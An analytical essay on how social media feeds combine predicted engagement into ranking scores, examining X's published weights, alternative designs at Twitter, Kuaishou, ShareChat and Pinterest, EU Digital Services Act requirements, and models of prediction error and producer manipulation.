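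Some effects of a feed don't appear in engagement figures. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and also shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, which the company's usual metrics would not have recorded.

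### Every method needs a reference

A researcher needs a benchmark to show that one score tracks value better than another, and every candidate can mislead. Surveys seem the most direct, but their results depend on what users are asked. In the experiment with news articles, one system scores higher on "Did you enjoy it?" and the other on "Are you better off?" Kuaishou's question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", could be read either way.

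Li and colleagues chose their wording deliberately, citing the theory of experienced utility, which holds that asking people about an experience directly is a good way to find out how they feel about it. They distinguish this from asking about long-term interests or moral values, so their reference is how a video feels while someone is watching it. That is a reasonable goal for a video app, but it isn't the same as what users value on reflection.

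People's answers can also differ from their behavior for reasons other than temptation. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because people may say what they think researchers want to hear. Even sincere answers can produce a feed that worries its designers. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, but Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matching people's values too closely could become "value echo chambers". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the team also suggests ranking by values that people share across political divides. A platform that did this would use a social goal as its standard instead of each user's wishes.

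Retention is easier to measure than satisfaction, but people also return out of habit. The survey question that Bakhshi and colleagues found best at predicting return visits is a good early sign of retention. That doesn't show it measures value, because a question that measured compulsive use would also predict return visits.

An anchor is as ambiguous as the button designers choose for it. Setting weights by hand doesn't avoid this problem. Milli, Pierson and Garg call the degree to which a behaviour reflects value its "value-faithfulness", and in their model the best weights depend on it. An employee who follows that advice needs some basis for estimating value-faithfulness. An employee who just picks a number still makes that estimate implicitly, without recording it.

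An explicit reference can be tested, which is the best reply to the worry about references. Twitter's model assumed that nobody values a notification after pressing "See less often" on it. Researchers could ask a sample of people who had just pressed the button whether they were glad to have seen the notification, and correct the model if some said yes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users value half of all items and press the button on 2% of them. In the simplest version of the model, pressing depends only on value and users never press the button on items they value, so the press rate on unvalued items must be 4%. If users press it on 1% of the items they retweet and 1.5% of those they click, the probability of value is 0.75 for a retweet and 0.63 for a click. If the survey instead finds that users valued 20% of the items on which they pressed the button, the press rate becomes 3.2%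 on unvalued items and 0.8% on valued ones, and the probability of value rises to 0.92 for a retweet and 0.71 for a click.

The estimates change considerably, but a retweet still counts for more than a click. An anchor can be wrong about many items and still put behaviours in the right order, as long as its errors don't depend on what else the user did. The survey should therefore also check whether pressing the anchor button means something different after a click, which would be more damaging than a consistent error.

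This advantage exists only if someone runs the survey, and Milli, Belli and Hardt do not report one. It is also not unique to value inference, since a company could show users a sample of posts, ask which they valued, and check whether its weighted sum or its inferred value ranks those posts higher. Shao and colleagues ran a similar test when they scored rankings against Kuaishou's questionnaire answers, but they compared only trained models, not the hand-tuned formula that such models had replaced.

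## Who can read and change the objective

A company that ran such a survey and disliked the result would have to change how it ranks posts. Supporters of hand-set weights say the great advantage of these weights is that anyone can read them and an engineer can edit them in minutes. X is the best test of that claim, because its 2026 system replaced hand-built features with a transformer but kept a weighted sum on top. X now publishes the weights.

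### The weights of 2023 and 2026

Outsiders can read a weighted sum only if the company releases the weights. In the code that Twitter released in March 2023, each weight was an adjustable setting with a default of zero and an allowed range of −10,000 to 10,000, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. The actual values were in a separate file, so a reader of the code could see that replies had a weight but not what it was. Early accounts of the values conflicted. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, valued a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, users had found that likes outweighed retweets. Twitter's engineers then said that the weights people were discussing dated from Jack Dorsey's time as chief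 executive, and replaced them with current ones.

X began the same way with its new system. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the weights appeared to be missing from the code. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the January release would not help anyone trying to understand how X works. On 13 August 2026, X added the weights it uses in production, along with the code that trains and runs its prediction model. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), lists the main weights. The table compares them with the revised 2023 weights, as reproduced by the software company PostEverywhere. Dashes mark actions that these summaries do not list.

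| Predicted action | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 | – |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | – |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | – |
| Quote, or send in a direct message | – | 5 each |
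| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| Open the post | – | 0.4 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | "Not interested" −43.2, mute −58.8, block −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Accounts of the August weights conflict too. Social Media Today relays a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, and its figures match Antipov's apart from rounding. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* reports a weight of 8 for a follow and 80 times the weight of a like for a copied link. The 8 is probably a ratio mistaken for a weight, since a follow at 4 has eight times the weight of a like at 0.5.

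The weights in the two columns multiply predictions from two different models, so they can't show on their own that X now cares less about replies and reports. The weight on replies went from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times, and the weight on reports went from 738 times to 468.

### Why a weight is not an importance

After the August release, people misread the figure of 468 to mean that one report cancels out 468 likes. On 14 August, X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct this. The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. The engineers also wrote that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the ranking at all.

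Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, to the score. The predicted report changes it by 0.0001 × −234, or −0.0234. The weights differ in size by a factor of 468, but the contributions nearly cancel. The table adds three more actions for the same invented post.

| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
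|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5% | 0.5 | +0.0250 |
| Reply | 0.4% | 5 | +0.0200 |
| Share by copying the link | 0.02% | 20 | +0.0040 |
| Not interested | 0.03% | −43.2 | −0.0130 |
| Report | 0.01% | −234 | −0.0234 |

Copying a link has the largest positive weight but makes the smallest contribution. Social Media Today nonetheless advised brands that the best way to reach more people on X is to get users to share links to the brands' posts.

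A very small weight can matter a lot for the same reason. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, X gives each second of expected viewing time a weight of 0.004. At that rate, it takes 125 seconds to equal a certain like, but no like is certain. If the post in the table also has an expected viewing time of eight seconds, viewing time adds 0.032, more than the 0.025 from the 5% chance of a like. JOPR warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions, so this is only a rough guide.

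The size of a term's contribution doesn't show how much it affects the ranking either, because a ranking depends on differences between posts. If a user's candidate posts all have between a 4% and a 6% chance of a like, their like contributions run from 0.02 to 0.03, a gap of 0.01. If their chance of a report runs from 0.001% to 0.1%, their report contributions run from −0.002 to −0.234, a gap more than 20 times as wide. The report term would then affect the order of that user's feed far more than the like term. If another user's candidates all had the same 0.01% chance of a report, the report term would lower every score by 0.0234 without changing the order.

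How much a weight matters therefore varies from user to user, and working it out requires the predictions for many posts, which X has in its logs. Someone who has only the published weights can state the rule but can't tell which parts of it affect the ranking most.

### How new predictions change an old weight

A company can also change a weight's effect without editing it, most simply by recalibrating a prediction. A model is calibrated if the things it gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. Suppose X's model has been predicting twice the true chance of a report, and engineers correct it. The predicted chance for the post above falls from 0.01% to 0.005%, and the report term shrinks from −0.0234 to −0.0117. The effect on the ranking is the same as if someone had halved the weight to −117. To keep the old balance, an employee would have to double the weight to −468, which an outsider might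 well mistake for a harsher penalty on posts likely to be reported.

A new weight can exactly undo a correction that is the same for every post, but no single weight can do so when the new model raises some predictions and lowers others.

Better predictions change how a weight affects the ranking, even when the average prediction stays the same. A model that can't predict which posts people will report might give every post a 0.01% chance of being reported. A better model might give 90% of posts a 0.001% chance and the other 10% a 0.091% chance. The average is still 0.01%, and both models can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the report weight is −234 in both cases. Under the first model, it has no effect on the order. Under the second, it lowers the scores of most posts by 0.002 and the rest by 0.213, enough to send nearly all of those to the bottom.

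X does change its predictions in this way. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide, October 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new predictor of viewing time. If the new predictor raised the expected viewing time of a long post from eight seconds to twelve, the post's score would rise by 0.016 at the August weight of 0.004 per second. Arvind Narayanan had praised Twitter's 2023 formula for apparently leaving out such predictions, because ranking by how long people pause on a post promotes things they can't help staring at. The 2026 formula includes one, and its influence can grow without any change to the weight.

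Correlated predictions complicate matters further. Posts that draw replies also tend to draw quotes, and some of them draw reports. When predicted replies rise, the score therefore changes through several terms at once:

effective weight of replies = w(reply) + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …

Here w₁, w₂, … are the weights of the other actions, and each b is how many points that action's predicted probability tends to rise when the predicted probability of a reply rises by one point. If b were 0.2 for quotes and 0.01 for reports (invented figures), the effective weight of a reply at the August weights would be 5 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.01 × 234, or 3.66.

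If an engineer cuts the reply weight by 60%, from 5 to 2, the effective weight falls by 82%, to 0.66. If replies were uncorrelated with reports, the same edit would cut the effective weight by 50%, from 6 to 3. The engineer can calculate exactly how each post's score will change from its predictions, but has to measure the correlations to know how far argumentative posts will fall as a group.

### From a score to an audience

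X wants people to find out for themselves whether the platform is limiting their reach, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the 2023 release that people can't determine this from either scores or code.

Narayanan gives the example of Twitter Blue, the paid subscription. The code multiplied subscribers' scores by between two and four, but the increase in their audience could be smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the tweet. He calls it completely incorrect to read the multiplier as two to four times the audience. Only Twitter could know the actual increase, and only if it had run an A/B test.

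Part of the reason is that a feed has a cut-off. JOPR reports that X selects 50 posts for a request and shows 35 of them. If doubling a post's score moves it from 200th to 60th in someone's ranking, that person still doesn't see it, but they probably do if it moves from 60th to 20th. The other part is that the multiplier also affects later predictions. People who see a post may reply to it or share it, their actions become training data, and the new predictions affect who sees the next post.

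X also adjusts the weighted sum before it produces a feed. JOPR's walk-through describes these steps:

1. If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, the system squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
2. It can lift one little-seen post by an author with under 1,000 followers to about the 15th or 16th place.
3. It multiplies the scores of repeated posts by one author by 0.625 for the second, 0.4375 for the third and so on, down to a minimum of 0.25.
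4. It multiplies the scores of posts by strangers by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows.
5. It reselects among roughly the top 150 posts to avoid showing many similar ones.

The first of these steps makes the outcome very sensitive to small predicted probabilities. The five contributions in the invented example add up to about 0.013. If the chance of a report rose from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the total would become negative and the post would drop into the bottom band. Raising the weight on reports after that would hardly matter for this post. The complete system isn't linear, even though each term is linear and therefore easy to read.

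X has removed hand-engineered features "and most heuristics", according to its documentation, quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Employees evidently still choose many numbers besides the weights. Those numbers are public, but Kumari reports that X withholds the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because spammers could use them to avoid detection. Labels from the filtering systems can keep a post out of strangers' feeds while followers still see it, whatever its score. X is testing a page called Under the Hood where some users can look up the labels on their accounts and posts. Authors who are puzzled by how a post was distributed may learn more from these labels than from the weights.

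Pensler writes in *Auf GitHub* that outsiders can run parts of the August release outside X, including the scoring and ranking system, and that the company wants people to audit the release. X supplies synthetic data for this because real data would expose what users do. Narayanan points out that two models trained on the same data by different methods will usually behave more alike than two trained by the same method on different data. A copy of X's model trained on synthetic data may therefore rank posts quite differently from the original, which limits what an audit can show.

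Narayanan thought the formula was the most important thing Twitter had revealed, and wanted platforms to publish how they configure their systems, whether or not they release code. The formula was also of some use to users, because its large negative weight on feedback such as "not interested" meant they could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking posts they didn't want. But the effects of ranking on people have to be measured in experiments, because no one can work them out from a list of weights. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that, in the study that switched X users between feeds, the shift in political opinions persisted after people went back to a chronological feed.

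### One weight from August to December

The "not interested" weight is an example of how much an outsider can learn by watching a weight change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the X user ThePeterMick, gives that weight's history since the August release.

| Date in 2026 | Weight on "not interested" | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | – |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10.0% |
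| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10.0% |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% |
| December | −55.72 | 5.0% |

The first two increases are exactly 10%. Multiplying −43.2 by 1.1 twice gives −52.272, a value that an algorithm searching freely for the best weight would be unlikely to reach. The December increase is 5% to the nearest hundredth. This pattern suggests that people were raising the weight in round steps, perhaps checking an A/B test after each one, but a company could also let an algorithm move a weight by at most 10% at a time. The November step follows no obvious round percentage, and by December other weights had values that look more like the output of a search, such as 0.708 for a like and 0.274 for a click.

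Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so whether X became stricter about unwanted posts depends on which weights are compared. The weight of "not interested" grew by 29% between August and December, but the like weight grew faster, so "not interested" fell from 86.4 to 78.7 times the weight of a like. Relative to copied links, whose weight stayed at 20, it rose by the full 29%. Reports kept a weight of −234 but fell from 468 to about 331 times the weight of a like.

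The effect of changing a weight also depends on the model's predictions. If X had retrained its model and the typical predicted chance of "not interested" had fallen by a fifth, the larger weight would have done little more than offset the drop. An outsider who sees the edit can't tell whether X was changing its policy or doing routine maintenance.

Following the edits also takes effort. The December release changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines. ThePeterMick reads each release with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and JOPR's walk-through also relied on AI. Counts of the terms differ. X's documentation lists 15 actions, JOPR counts about 60 predictions and ThePeterMick counts 31 scores. Some settings are missing from the public code, including a switch that would show whether X has begun to cancel reply points for posts it labels as reply bait.

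### Where each design lets people intervene

Hand-set weights do give people inside the company direct control. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the reply section felt like a "battleground" with strangers and announced a change that would show people's posts more often to accounts that they follow and that follow them back. The August code appears to contain this change. For original posts between such accounts, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, for a total of 20. The boost grows with the viewer's likelihood of replying and is almost zero when a reply is unlikely.

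Other designs put the decision in different places.

| Design | What a designer edits | What must be retrained or refitted | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set weights, as at X | The weight on each behaviour | Nothing | Anyone with the weights can read the rule; staff with logged predictions can recompute a score |
| Anchor model, as at Twitter | The anchor, the network of dependencies and the assumed shares of valued items | The value model, then any ranking model trained on its output | Analysts with the logs; researchers who survey users about the anchor |
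| Trained combining model, as at Kuaishou | The labels, the loss function and the inputs | The combining network | Engineers, mostly by testing the system as a whole |
| Learned weights for everyone, as at ShareChat | The target metric and the range of weights to try | The estimate of which weights work best | Anyone with the weights can read the rule; staff can test whether it improves the target |
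| Learned weights for each request, as at Pinterest | The balance between outcomes and the allowed weights | Nothing for a new balance; the weight-setting network for a new outcome | Staff with the request's log can recompute scores, but not easily explain the weights |

A manager at X who wants replies to count for less can edit one weight. Twitter's anchor model has no reply weight to edit, because the model inferred from the logs that a reply is strong evidence of value. The manager would have to show that something in the model is wrong, for instance that people who reply are less likely to press "See less often" for reasons unrelated to value. An analyst could then add that link to the network and refit it. Overriding the model's figure for replies would be quicker, but it would bring back a hand-set weight.

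This resistance is useful because people who want to change an anchor model must argue from claims about users that a survey could test. A manager at X can lower the reply weight on a hunch or because of bad press, and nothing in the system requires a reason. But few people could join an argument about whether clicking is a parent of the anchor, because it requires statistics that the public didn't need when arguing over Facebook's fivefold weight on emoji reactions.

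At Kuaishou, the manager would change the labels or the loss and wait for a new model. ShareChat's staff could limit the range of the reply weight before the algorithm searches, or pick a target metric that falls when users quarrel. Either way, they could read the resulting weight, but the algorithm would have chosen it because it scored well. Pinterest's alpha setting is easier still to change, but it balances outcomes for a whole request, so it is a clumsy way to deal with one behaviour.

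Engineers who can edit a weight don't necessarily know what the edit will do. X's engineers can change a weight immediately, but then have to run a test to see the effect. Pinterest's engineers could forecast roughly how saves and related-Pin impressions would respond before they changed the live feed, because the company had been randomising weights all along. A company with hand-set weights could also randomise them to get the same kind of forecast, while keeping a formula that people can read.

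### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, deals with recommender systems in two articles. Article 27 applies to online platforms in general, with an exemption for small companies. It has three main requirements:

- The platform's terms and conditions must set out, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender systems and any options users have to change or influence them.
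- The description must explain why the system suggests particular things to a user. It has to cover at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.
- If users can choose between several ways of ordering items, they must be able to switch at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the part of the service where the ranking appears.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including to predict their interests or behaviour.

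Neither article requires a company to publish weights or code, and publishing them isn't enough to comply. A configuration file on a site for programmers is not part of the terms and conditions, and few users would call it plain language. A list of raw weights could also mislead people about relative importance, as the claim about 468 likes did. A better notice would rank the criteria by how much they change the order of a typical feed, which X could calculate from its logs, and explain the choice behind each. X's engineers have already explained one choice in their code, writing that rare actions need larger weights.

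Companies can also describe their criteria without numbers. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* lists predictions used to order comments, such as how likely the viewer is to like a comment, and the signals that inform each prediction. A list like this covers the criteria, but to meet Article 27 in full, a platform would also have to explain why some criteria count for more than others.

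An anchor model could meet that requirement rather well. A platform could tell users that it treats a retweet as strong evidence of value because people seldom press "See less often" on things they retweet, and most people could follow and dispute that reason. The notice would have to mention the anchor and the designers' main assumptions about it, since the inferred importance of every other signal depends on them.

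When weights are learned, the accurate explanation for their values is the target they were chosen to improve. ShareChat could publish its nine weights and say that an algorithm chose them because they improved a measure related to users coming back. Pinterest could publish the average weights and their range, and explain that the system picks a pair for each request to balance saves against related Pins. But such a notice would poorly describe the feed of a user whose weights differ greatly from the average.

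A trained combining model makes the task harder because it has no weights on behaviours to describe. Kuaishou's engineers measured how closely the final ranking followed each prediction, and a company could use such a measurement to list the significant criteria. To give the reasons, it would have to explain which responses count as positive in training and how the loss balances them. The law doesn't rule this design out, but the company would have to measure the system's priorities after building it in order to describe them.

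Offering users a choice is easiest with a weighted sum, because a platform can store several sets of weights and apply whichever one a person picks without retraining. It could even let people set the weights themselves, but a slider marked "replies" would have the problem described earlier, because moving it halfway might change one person's feed completely and another's hardly at all. Article 27 governs how a platform explains such options and makes them available if they exist, but doesn't require it to offer any.

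Hand-set weights have no advantage under Article 38. All of these designs start from predictions of what a particular user will do, which is profiling whether people or a model combine the predictions. A very large platform therefore needs to offer a feed without profiling alongside its main one. The obvious choice is a chronological list of posts from accounts the user follows. The platform could also keep the formula but replace the personal predictions with averages for all users, so that users with the same candidate posts would see them in the same order. X could run that feed with its existing weights, although employees would probably want to adjust them, since average probabilities vary much less from post to post than personal ones do.

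## Prediction error and manipulation by content producers

A feed ranks posts by predictions of what people will do, no matter who chooses the weights. Those predictions contain errors, which are larger for some behaviours than for others. Producers can also learn which behaviours count and find ways to provoke them. Milli and colleagues include both problems in the formal model they use to work out the best weights.

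### Two producers and one user

In the model, two producers each offer one item, and the platform decides which of them a single user sees first. The user values one item more than the other. For each behaviour, the platform's prediction for an item has four parts:

prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

Bias is the user's tendency to take this action on this item more or less often than expected from its value. For example, an item with a teasing headline has a positive bias for clicks. Noise is the error from training on limited data, and it follows a bell curve with a mean of zero. Effort is whatever the producer does to provoke the action without improving the item.

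Behaviours differ in three properties:

- **Value-faithfulness (F)** is the average gap between the predictions for the better item and the worse one, before any effort.
- **Variance (σ²)** measures how noisy the predictions are. Likes, for example, may be harder to predict than clicks if the platform has much less data on them.
- **Strategy-robustness (A)** is how costly the behaviour is to manipulate. An effort of e costs the producer ½Ae², so doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

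The ranking score is the usual weighted sum. The user's benefit is the probability that the better item ranks first, and a producer's benefit is the probability that its item ranks first minus the cost of effort.

### The best weights for the user

Leave effort out for now. The better item's average lead, M, and the variance of the noise in that lead, S², are

M = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

S² = 2(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …)

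The 2 is there because each item has its own noise. The better item comes first with probability Φ(M/S), where Φ again converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The best weights are therefore those that maximize M/S.

Raising one weight slightly increases the lead in proportion to F and the variance in proportion to wσ². At the best weights, every behaviour must offer the same gain in lead for each unit of added variance, since otherwise the platform could do better by shifting weight from one behaviour to another. F/(wσ²) is therefore the same for all of them, which gives the rule:

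weight ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose a like has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 4, while a click has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 1. The rule gives weights of 0.8/4 = 0.2 for the like and 0.4/1 = 0.4 for the click. The like is twice as faithful but gets half the weight because its predictions have four times the variance.

| Weight on like : weight on click | Average lead (M) | Standard deviation of noise (S) | Better item comes first |
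|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 (the rule) | 1.6 | 4.00 | 65.5% |
| 1 : 1 | 1.2 | 3.16 | 64.8% |
| 2 : 1 (faithfulness alone) | 2.0 | 5.83 | 63.4% |
| 1 : 0 | 0.8 | 2.83 | 61.1% |
| 0 : 1 | 0.4 | 1.41 | 61.1% |

The top three rows are close together, which is another example of Dawes's flat maximum. Better predictions would help more than better weights. If engineers cut the variance of likes from 4 to 1 and changed the weights so that a like counted twice as much as a click, as it then should, the better item could come first 74% of the time. With the old weights, it would come first 69% of the time.

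The rule also applies to X's practice of giving rare actions larger weights. Suppose a platform estimates each rate from 1,000 views of a post. People like valued posts on 6% of views and other posts on 4%, and they copy the links on 0.03% and 0.01% of views, respectively. Counting errors are smaller in absolute terms for rare actions, so the rule gives a copied link more weight than a like, but only 2.4 times as much. Twitter's original approach, which made actions contribute equally on average, would give it 250 times as much. A real prediction network pools data from many posts, so its errors won't follow this pattern exactly, but rarity alone is a weak reason for a large weight.

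The model assumes that prediction errors for different behaviours are independent. If one network overestimates both replies and quotes on the same posts, the simple rule counts that shared error twice.

The rule is exact only for two items. In simulations with more items, Milli and colleagues compared it with the weights that most often put a valued item above an unvalued one. The two sets of weights matched when all valued items drew similar behaviour but differed when valued items varied. In one simulation, the predictions for valued items averaged 1 for clicks and 3 for recommending the item to others, with variances of 0.1 and 2, while unvalued items averaged 0 on both. The rule puts 87% of the weight on clicks, even though some valued items drew almost none. Treating the variation between items as extra noise would lower that share to about 73%. Posts on a real feed vary at least as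 much, so the rule is better for narrowing down which weights to test than for setting them. For example, if one behaviour is both less faithful and noisier than another, a team can skip testing weights that favour it over the other.

### What manipulation changes

Now let the producers respond. A little more effort on a behaviour raises a producer's score in proportion to its weight. How much that improves the producer's chance of coming first depends on how close the contest is, which the model measures by the height of the noise curve at the current gap in scores, f. A producer keeps adding effort until the next bit costs as much as it gains:

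effort = f × weight / strategy-robustness

Both producers have the same costs. They also have the same f, because each producer's gain in the chance of first place is the other's loss. They therefore solve the same equation and put in equal effort. Their efforts cancel, so the better item comes first exactly as often as before. The best weights for the user don't change, and strategy-robustness has no effect on them.

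Producers do lose, because each puts in effort that only cancels out the other's. If clicks have a robustness of 1 and likes 4, the user's best weights from the example lead each producer to lose 0.018 to this effort, measured on the same scale as the probability of coming first. If the platform ranked by likes alone, each would lose only 0.002, but the user would see the better item first 61% of the time instead of 65.5%. Giving more weight to behaviours that are hard to fake therefore helps producers, but it hurts the user when the platform predicts those behaviours less well.

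Producers put the most effort into manipulation when predictions are moderately noisy. When predictions are very noisy, the ranking is close to random, and when they are very precise, the better item is almost certain to rank higher, so extra effort gains little in either case.

The result for users depends on the producers having equal costs. Suppose the producer of the worse item is a content farm that can provoke clicks at a quarter of the usual cost. The two producers' efforts no longer cancel out, and under the same weights the better item comes first only 54% of the time. Ranking by likes alone, which are harder to manipulate, would still put it first 61% of the time, so the user would now be better off with that ranking. The result also requires manipulation to be fairly expensive. If it is very cheap, the producer of the worse item can gain from a large burst of effort, and equal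 effort is no longer an equilibrium.

The model also assumes that producers' effort doesn't improve their items, and Milli and colleagues point out that their result would fail if it did. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) assumes instead that producers pay to raise the quality of their content and earn money each time the platform recommends it. The platform chooses how to allocate recommendations, for instance by always picking the best item or by picking at random among all but the worst. In that setting, competition can benefit users. But the paper uses engagement as its proxy for user welfare, so it assumes there is no gap between engagement and value.

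A newspaper that wants more shares can report a story more thoroughly or write an angrier headline. Real producers do some of each, but the angrier headline usually takes less work. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) observe in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that creators tend to shift towards formats and topics they know draw high engagement.

### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested the weight rule on a dataset of about 70 million web links, each shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times. The dataset breaks down views and reactions by age group, gender and political leaning. They used the 2017 data and kept only links with at least 100,000 views in a month, which accounted for 90% of all link views.

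The test covered six reactions, the like and the five emoji. The researchers assumed that a "love" shows one unit of value. For each of the other reactions, they used the correlation between its counts and those of "love" as its faithfulness. They estimated variance by repeatedly resampling the data and measuring how much the predicted reaction rates changed. They then compared three sets of weights.

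| Weights | How they are set | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| User-optimal | Faithfulness divided by variance, from the previous month | Love and wow |
| Faithfulness only | Faithfulness, from the previous month | Love and like |
| Facebook's | 1 for a like and 5 for every other reaction | The five emoji reactions |

Each month's weights ranked the next month's links. The user-optimal weights produced the most total value. Their top-ranked links also included less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites that scored higher on a quality measure combining several experts' ratings. Milli and colleagues state the direction of these effects but not their size.

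The researchers defined a link's value as its reactions multiplied by their faithfulness, so no other weights could beat the faithfulness-only weights if predictions were perfect. Weights that account for noise did beat them, which suggests that noise matters in practice.

But the test is weak evidence of what users valued, because the researchers used the "love" reaction to define value both when they set the weights and when they judged the results. Audience size also confounds the correlations. A link that many people see gets more reactions of every kind, so even anger can correlate with love. The findings on misinformation and website quality are more persuasive, because neither was part of the definition of value.

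Some of the difference in weights may also come from the method. In the theory, faithfulness is a gap between two predictions, so, like variance, it is larger for common actions. A correlation doesn't scale this way, so dividing it by variance favours rare reactions, whose variances tend to be small. This may be why "wow" did better than "like". Facebook had also added random noise to the counts to protect privacy, and the noise in likes had nearly five times the variance of the noise in each emoji reaction. A platform ranking from its own logs wouldn't have that noise.

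The test was also easier than real ranking. The weights came from the previous month, but the predicted reaction rates came from the same month as the links being ranked. The predictions were the same for every user, and nobody saw the re-ranked links. The "Facebook" weights covered only reactions, whereas the company's full formula also counted many other behaviours.

The test also didn't measure how producers would respond to the new weights. Milli and colleagues suggest using misinformation and website quality as early signs of what a set of weights would encourage, since weights that reward poor sites give people a reason to make more of them. That is plausible, but all the links in the data predate the new weights.

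A company could replace the "love" reaction with a survey that asks which items people valued, and compare how often each behaviour occurs on valued and unvalued items. The comparison has to use the rate within each group. Suppose people valued 80 of 100 items, and liked 16 of those and 4 of the other 20. The like rate is 20% in both groups, so the company can't infer from a like whether someone valued an item. Milli and colleagues describe this comparison correctly in words, but their printed equation divides both counts by the same total, which would give likes a faithfulness of 0.12 in this example.

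The company would hardly need the formula if it had enough survey answers. A model fitted to predict the answers from the predicted behaviours would learn to give noisy predictions less weight, and could also allow for errors that several predictions share. So prediction error is not a good reason to have people set weights, and any advantage people have must be in dealing with producers.

### X's labels for bait

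X's recent efforts against reply bait are a useful test of whether people deal with manipulation by content producers better than models do, because X publishes much of its code and changes it often.

Grok, X's language model, labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, whatever the size of the account. X describes the reply label's effect as follows: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The share and click labels do the same for predicted shares and clicks, and a post with the reply label also gets the click label. X added the labels on 19 November 2026 with the feature switched off. Since a release in December, the system has looked them up for the top 200 candidate posts while it builds a feed.

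The lookups appear to be live, but the public code omits the final switch inside the ranking step, so outsiders can't confirm that labelled posts have already lost their points. The penalty is probably active, because X would be unlikely to look up 200 posts for every feed and ignore the results.

If so, it can be severe. The invented post from earlier scored about 0.013 at X's August weights, including a contribution of 0.020 from predicted replies. Without that contribution, its score would be −0.007, and X ranks posts with negative scores below all the others.

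The label removes the points for replies only from posts written just to get replies, whereas lowering the reply weight would penalise every post that starts a conversation. In the model's terms, X is making replies harder to manipulate rather than reducing their weight.

This is hard to credit to people alone, since a model identifies which posts are bait and employees decide what happens to them. X's separate check for coordinated reply spam divides the work between model and people more finely, according to *excluded to reduce gameability*, a blogger's reading of the code. A language model flags suspected spam replies, and fixed rules written by engineers can overrule it. The rules discard the result if the model flagged only one post, if it did not flag the newest reply, or if the author of the original post has already replied to the suspected account. Otherwise, the reply's ranking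 score becomes zero.

In July 2026, X also began using Grok to remove accounts from its creator revenue-sharing programme for soliciting engagement (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). This could discourage engagement bait without any change to the ranking, at least among people who post for money.

### How well people anticipate producers

The employees who write these rules often find problems by trial and error. One rule penalises replies that arrive within seconds of a post. For 30 days, X hides such a reply from the For You feed and does not notify the person it answers, according to Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update*. In late November X exempted people whose handle appeared in the post, since they had good reason to answer quickly. People answering a reply to their own post still risked the penalty, and a test in X's code confirmed that this was intended. Employees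 had not foreseen that the rule would affect ordinary conversations, and about a week later X exempted these people too and rewrote the test.

They have been slower to address the reply weight itself. Nikita Bier said that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more of the posts that provoked them, but the 15-fold boost for friends' posts came only in July 2026, more than three years after Twitter published its large weight on replies. Bier claimed that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude but gave no data, and the reporter who wrote Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* had not noticed the improvement in their own feed.

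The remedy also gives producers a new signal to manipulate. X now gives extra weight to replies between people who follow each other, and Kahawatungu already advises readers to follow people back and concentrate on such replies. Following someone back takes only one tap, so if many producers take the advice, a mutual follow will become weaker evidence of friendship, and the boost will promote more strangers. The same article tells readers to stop asking people to copy links, because the code checks for this, so at least some of the advice discourages manipulation.

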